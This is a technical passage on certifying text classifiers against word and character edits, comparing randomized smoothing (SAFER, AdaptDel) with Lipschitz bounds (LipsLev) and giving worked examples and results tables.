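Two other kinds of certificate avoid both enumeration and intervals. Randomized smoothing replaces the model's prediction with a vote among its predictions on thousands of randomly edited copies of the input. A Lipschitz certificate bounds how much a single edit can change the model's scores, and needs only one run of the model. With either method, the number of runs does not depend on how many variants the specification permits.

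### Voting over random edits

Given any classifier f and a rule for editing an input x at random, let g(x, c) be the probability that f gives the label c to a random edit of x. The smoothed classifier returns the label c with the largest g(x, c).

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The original f may still mislabel some variants, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the vote at deployment as well, which requires many runs of f for every answer.

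Voting helps because similar inputs have many random edits in common. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word independently with a random word from its perturbation set, a list of similar words. Suppose the set for "film" is {film, movie, picture, feature} and the set for "movie" is {film, movie, picture, flick}. The sets share three of their four words, so if two sentences differ only in this word, three quarters of their random edits coincide and g can differ by at most 1/4 for any label. If f labels 80% of one sentence's random edits correctly, it labels at least 55% of the other's correctly, so the correct label still wins the vote.

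For several changes, the overlaps multiply. For each position i, let o_i be the smallest overlap between the word's set and the set of any of its synonyms. With at most δ changes, take the δ smallest overlaps and compute

D = 1 − o_1 × o_2 × ⋯ × o_δ.

Then g(x, c) changes by at most D for every label c and every permitted variant. The correct label could lose D and the label with the next-highest share could gain D, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 2D. Ye and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the two labels' shares of the vote can improve this bound.

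The required lead grows quickly as more words change. Two words with an overlap of 3/4 give D = 7/16, so the lead must exceed 0.875. Three such words give D of about 0.58, so no lead is large enough. SAFER can still certify reviews in which every word may change, because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. A word's perturbation set contains the K nearest words among those connected to it by a chain of synonyms. If fewer than K words are connected, they all share the same set. Replacing one with another then leaves the random edits unchanged, so the vote cannot change.

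The choice of K is a compromise. For a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, Ye and colleagues report:

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 88.47% | 88.48% | 88.09% | 84.83% | 67.54% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58% | 77.32% | 81.16% | 79.98% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000, SAFER certifies nearly every review that the vote classifies correctly, but the edits destroy so much of the text that the vote is often wrong.

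### The sampling error

Nobody can compute g exactly for a long review, so SAFER estimates it from n random edits. For an error probability α and C labels, the estimated lead must exceed 2D by a further

2 √(ln(C/α) / 2n).

With n = 5,000, α = 0.01 and two labels, this margin is about 0.046. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

The 1% is the maximum probability, over the random draws, that the test passes an input that does not meet the condition for a certificate. SAFER is therefore not strictly sound. On the 1,250 IMDB reviews in the experiments, the test would issue at most about 12 unjustified certificates on average.

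For an LSTM and a sentence of 20 words with 8 synonyms each, 5,000 samples take 100,000 cell evaluations:

| Permitted synonyms | Prefix tree | Intervals | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 86,820 | 96 | 100,000 |
| Up to 3 | 3,151,140 | 131 | 100,000 |
| Any number | about 1.4 × 10^19 | 20 | 100,000 |

For two substitutions, sampling takes slightly more work than an exact check with shared prefixes. Sampling becomes worthwhile for larger budgets and longer texts, but intervals always take far less work.

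Sampling's main advantage is that it works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. Ye and colleagues applied SAFER to BERT, a large pretrained transformer. Without smoothing, BERT classified 91% of IMDB reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. The smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35% when every word could be replaced. With convolutional networks, SAFER certified 81.16% of the reviews, and the two interval methods from 2019 certified 79.74% and 78.74%. On Amazon reviews with five labels, SAFER certified only 24.92%, and the interval methods certified 14.00% and 12.36%.

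### SAFER and ARC on the same LSTM

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFER with ARC, their interval verifier, on IMDB. They trained a bidirectional LSTM with ARC, using SAFER's synonym sets, and allowed up to two substitutions. SAFER certified 86.7% of the reviews at a 1% significance level, and ARC certified 79.6% without sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues call the two figures incomparable because SAFER's guarantee is only statistical. That alone can't explain the gap of 7.1 points, since unjustified certificates should make up less than 1% of the reviews on average. More importantly, the two percentages describe different classifiers. ARC's figure is for the LSTM itself, and SAFER's is for a vote over the LSTM's predictions on randomly edited inputs, which may be more robust than the LSTM. Determining which verifier fails to certify more of the robust reviews would require the exhaustive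 accuracy of both classifiers, and computing it for the smoothed one would take thousands of runs for every variant.

The training also favoured ARC, because it minimised ARC's own bound. Ye and colleagues instead train the underlying model on random substitutions, and doing so here might have raised SAFER's figure further. The 79.6% is not evidence of an improvement over the 71.0% that ARC certified for two substitutions in its other IMDB experiment, because that experiment used different synonym lists.

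ARC's bound for two substitutions takes about as much computation as ten ordinary runs of the LSTM, compared with thousands for SAFER. SAFER also cannot cover the deletions and duplications that ARC handles, because its random edits never change the length of the text.

### Random deletion

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies a smoothed classifier against any insertion, deletion or replacement of words, although its random edits are only deletions. Deletions are enough because two texts that differ in a few words become identical once those words are removed.

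Suppose the vote deletes each word with a fixed probability p, and an attacker has replaced r words. With probability p^r, the random edit removes all r of them, and what is left could just as well have come from the original text. In the remaining cases, anything may happen. If the correct label had a share g of the vote before the attack, its share afterwards is therefore at least

g − (1 − p^r).

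With g = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the bound is 0.54 after five replacements and 0.48 after six, so a classifier with two labels is certified against five replacements. With p = 0.5, the bound falls below one half after a single replacement. Useful certificates therefore need a high deletion rate, so the model has to classify texts with most of their words missing.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. AdaptDel therefore raises the deletion rate with the length L:

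p(L) = max(0.9, 1 − k/L),

where k is a tenth of the average length in the dataset, rounded down. For IMDB, k is 23. A review of up to 230 words loses 90% of its words on average, and one of 1,000 words loses 97.7%, so that about 23 remain.

A variable deletion rate makes the proof harder because an inserted word lengthens the text and can raise the rate for all the other words. The original and modified texts can then produce the same shortened text with different probabilities, even when the inserted word is deleted. The proof groups the shortened texts by the number of words they retain, then assumes the worst case, in which the votes for the correct label come from the texts that the new rate makes least likely.

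The resulting bound depends only on the vote shares and the numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements, not on which words change. For r edits in total, there are (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 combinations to check, or 91 for r = 12. Checking them takes less than 5% of the running time, and the model runs take most of the rest.

The experiments used RoBERTa, another pretrained transformer, with 1,000 samples to find the winning label and 4,000 to certify it, at an error probability of 5%. A second version, AdaptDel+, divides the texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of remaining words in each group. The baseline, CERT-ED, deletes 90% of the words whatever the length. The table gives ordinary accuracy first, then the average number of word edits certified, with misclassified texts counted as zero. (The paper's main results table mislabels two of the datasets; the names here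 follow its other tables.)

| Dataset | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 5 labels | 69.25% | 58.57% / 0.75 | 56.98% / 0.99 | 56.22% / 0.77 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.48% | 88.26% / 2.35 | 87.99% / 2.86 | 88.06% / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.02% | 97.81% / 5.03 | 97.73% / 6.25 | 96.93% / 12.35 |
| LUN news articles | 99.16% | 98.20% / 4.94 | 97.88% / 5.65 | 95.09% / 10.69 |

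For the median email, the certificate from AdaptDel+ covers at least 10^72 variants, compared with about 10^38 for CERT-ED. Both numbers come from the same 5,000 samples. They are so large because the specification lets any word in the vocabulary appear anywhere.

That breadth is not always desirable, because in a short review an attacker may insert "not" or replace "good" with "bad", and the correct label should then change. A certificate for such edits requires the classifier to keep the same label. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

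Deleting words also makes each run faster. AdaptDel took 2.9 seconds per IMDB review and AdaptDel+ took 1.8, while RanMASK, which replaces 90% of the words with a mask symbol and so keeps the text at full length, took 13.3. AdaptDel+ also needs a one-time calibration of 8 to 12 hours per dataset.

### Bounding the effect of one edit

A function has a Lipschitz constant G if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than G × d. For a text classifier, the output is the lead of the right label's score over another label's, and the distance is the Levenshtein distance, counted in character edits. If one edit can reduce each lead by at most G, then k edits cannot change the answer when the lead over every other label exceeds kG.

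The difficulty is to find G when edits change the length of the text and shift the later characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues solve this problem in their method, LipsLev, with a distance that may first insert zero vectors into either sequence to line them up, and then adds up the remaining differences. They follow one edit through a convolutional network:

1. In the embedding layer, an inserted or deleted character adds or removes one vector, and a replacement swaps two. The change is at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
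2. A convolutional layer combines q neighbouring vectors, using one weight matrix for each of the q places. Every vector appears in q windows, so the change grows by at most the sum of the norms of the q matrices.
3. The ReLU function does not increase distances, and it leaves the zero vectors at zero.
4. The network adds up the vectors from all positions. The sum changes by no more than the distance between the two sequences.
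5. The lead is a weighted sum of the result, which multiplies the change by at most the norm of the difference between the two labels' weights.

The product of these factors is G. If the embedding contributes 2, the convolution 1.2 and the output weights 0.5, then G = 1.2, and a lead of 3.0 is enough for two edits but not three.

This guarantee is deterministic and requires no sampling, because G comes from the network's weights and the inequality holds for every pair of texts. It applies to the network itself instead of a vote. Once G is known, one ordinary run of the network gives the lead, and therefore the number of edits the guarantee covers.

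An ordinary network's constant is too large for this to work. On SST2, normal training gave 87.2% accuracy in one configuration, but G was about 129 and the method certified nothing. The researchers therefore divide each layer by its own constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This lowered the accuracy to 66.6%.

The main experiments used character-level networks with a single convolutional layer. The table shows, for each dataset, the version with the most LipsLev certificates for one edit:

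| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Robust to one edit (exhaustive) | Intervals, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles, because enumeration took over 16 minutes for each, compared with 0.014 seconds for LipsLev. On AG News, LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds, while enumeration and intervals each took about half a minute. The paper reports a speed-up of four to seven orders of magnitude, but the running times in its table give factors of roughly 900 to 140,000 over enumeration, or three to five orders.

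### Where the sensitivity bound is loose

Multiplying the layers' constants assumes that the worst case in each layer happens on the same input. Suppose two character vectors differ by 2 in their first coordinate only, and the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 1. The output changes by 0.2, but the product of the constants is 2. Each further layer can add another such mismatch. In tests with up to four convolutional layers, both ordinary and certified accuracy fell as the networks became deeper.

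The bound also assumes that every edit has as much effect as the worst possible one. At two edits on IMDB, 59.77% of texts withstood an attack, about ten times the share that LipsLev certified. A refinement that considers only replacements of characters in the actual text removes part of this overestimate.

Longer texts were easier to certify. On SST2, the sentences with a certificate averaged 127 characters and the others 98. This fits the design of the network, which adds up evidence from all positions, so the predicted class's lead can grow with the length of the text while the bound on the effect of one edit stays the same.

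The method does not extend directly to transformers. Their tokenizers merge characters into larger units before the network processes them, so bounding the effect of one typing error would also require a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer. In addition, standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The proof does not cover recurrent cells either.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del, a 2023 smoothing method with a fixed deletion rate, on their own networks. For one edit on the SST2 version in the table, it certified 21.10% of the sentences, slightly more than LipsLev. On AG News it certified 4.60%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 48.20%. It took 0.6 to 2.2 seconds per text. The comparison probably understates what smoothing can do, because they had trained these networks for LipsLev and not on texts with 90% of their characters missing. AdaptDel, in contrast, trains its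 model on the shortened texts.
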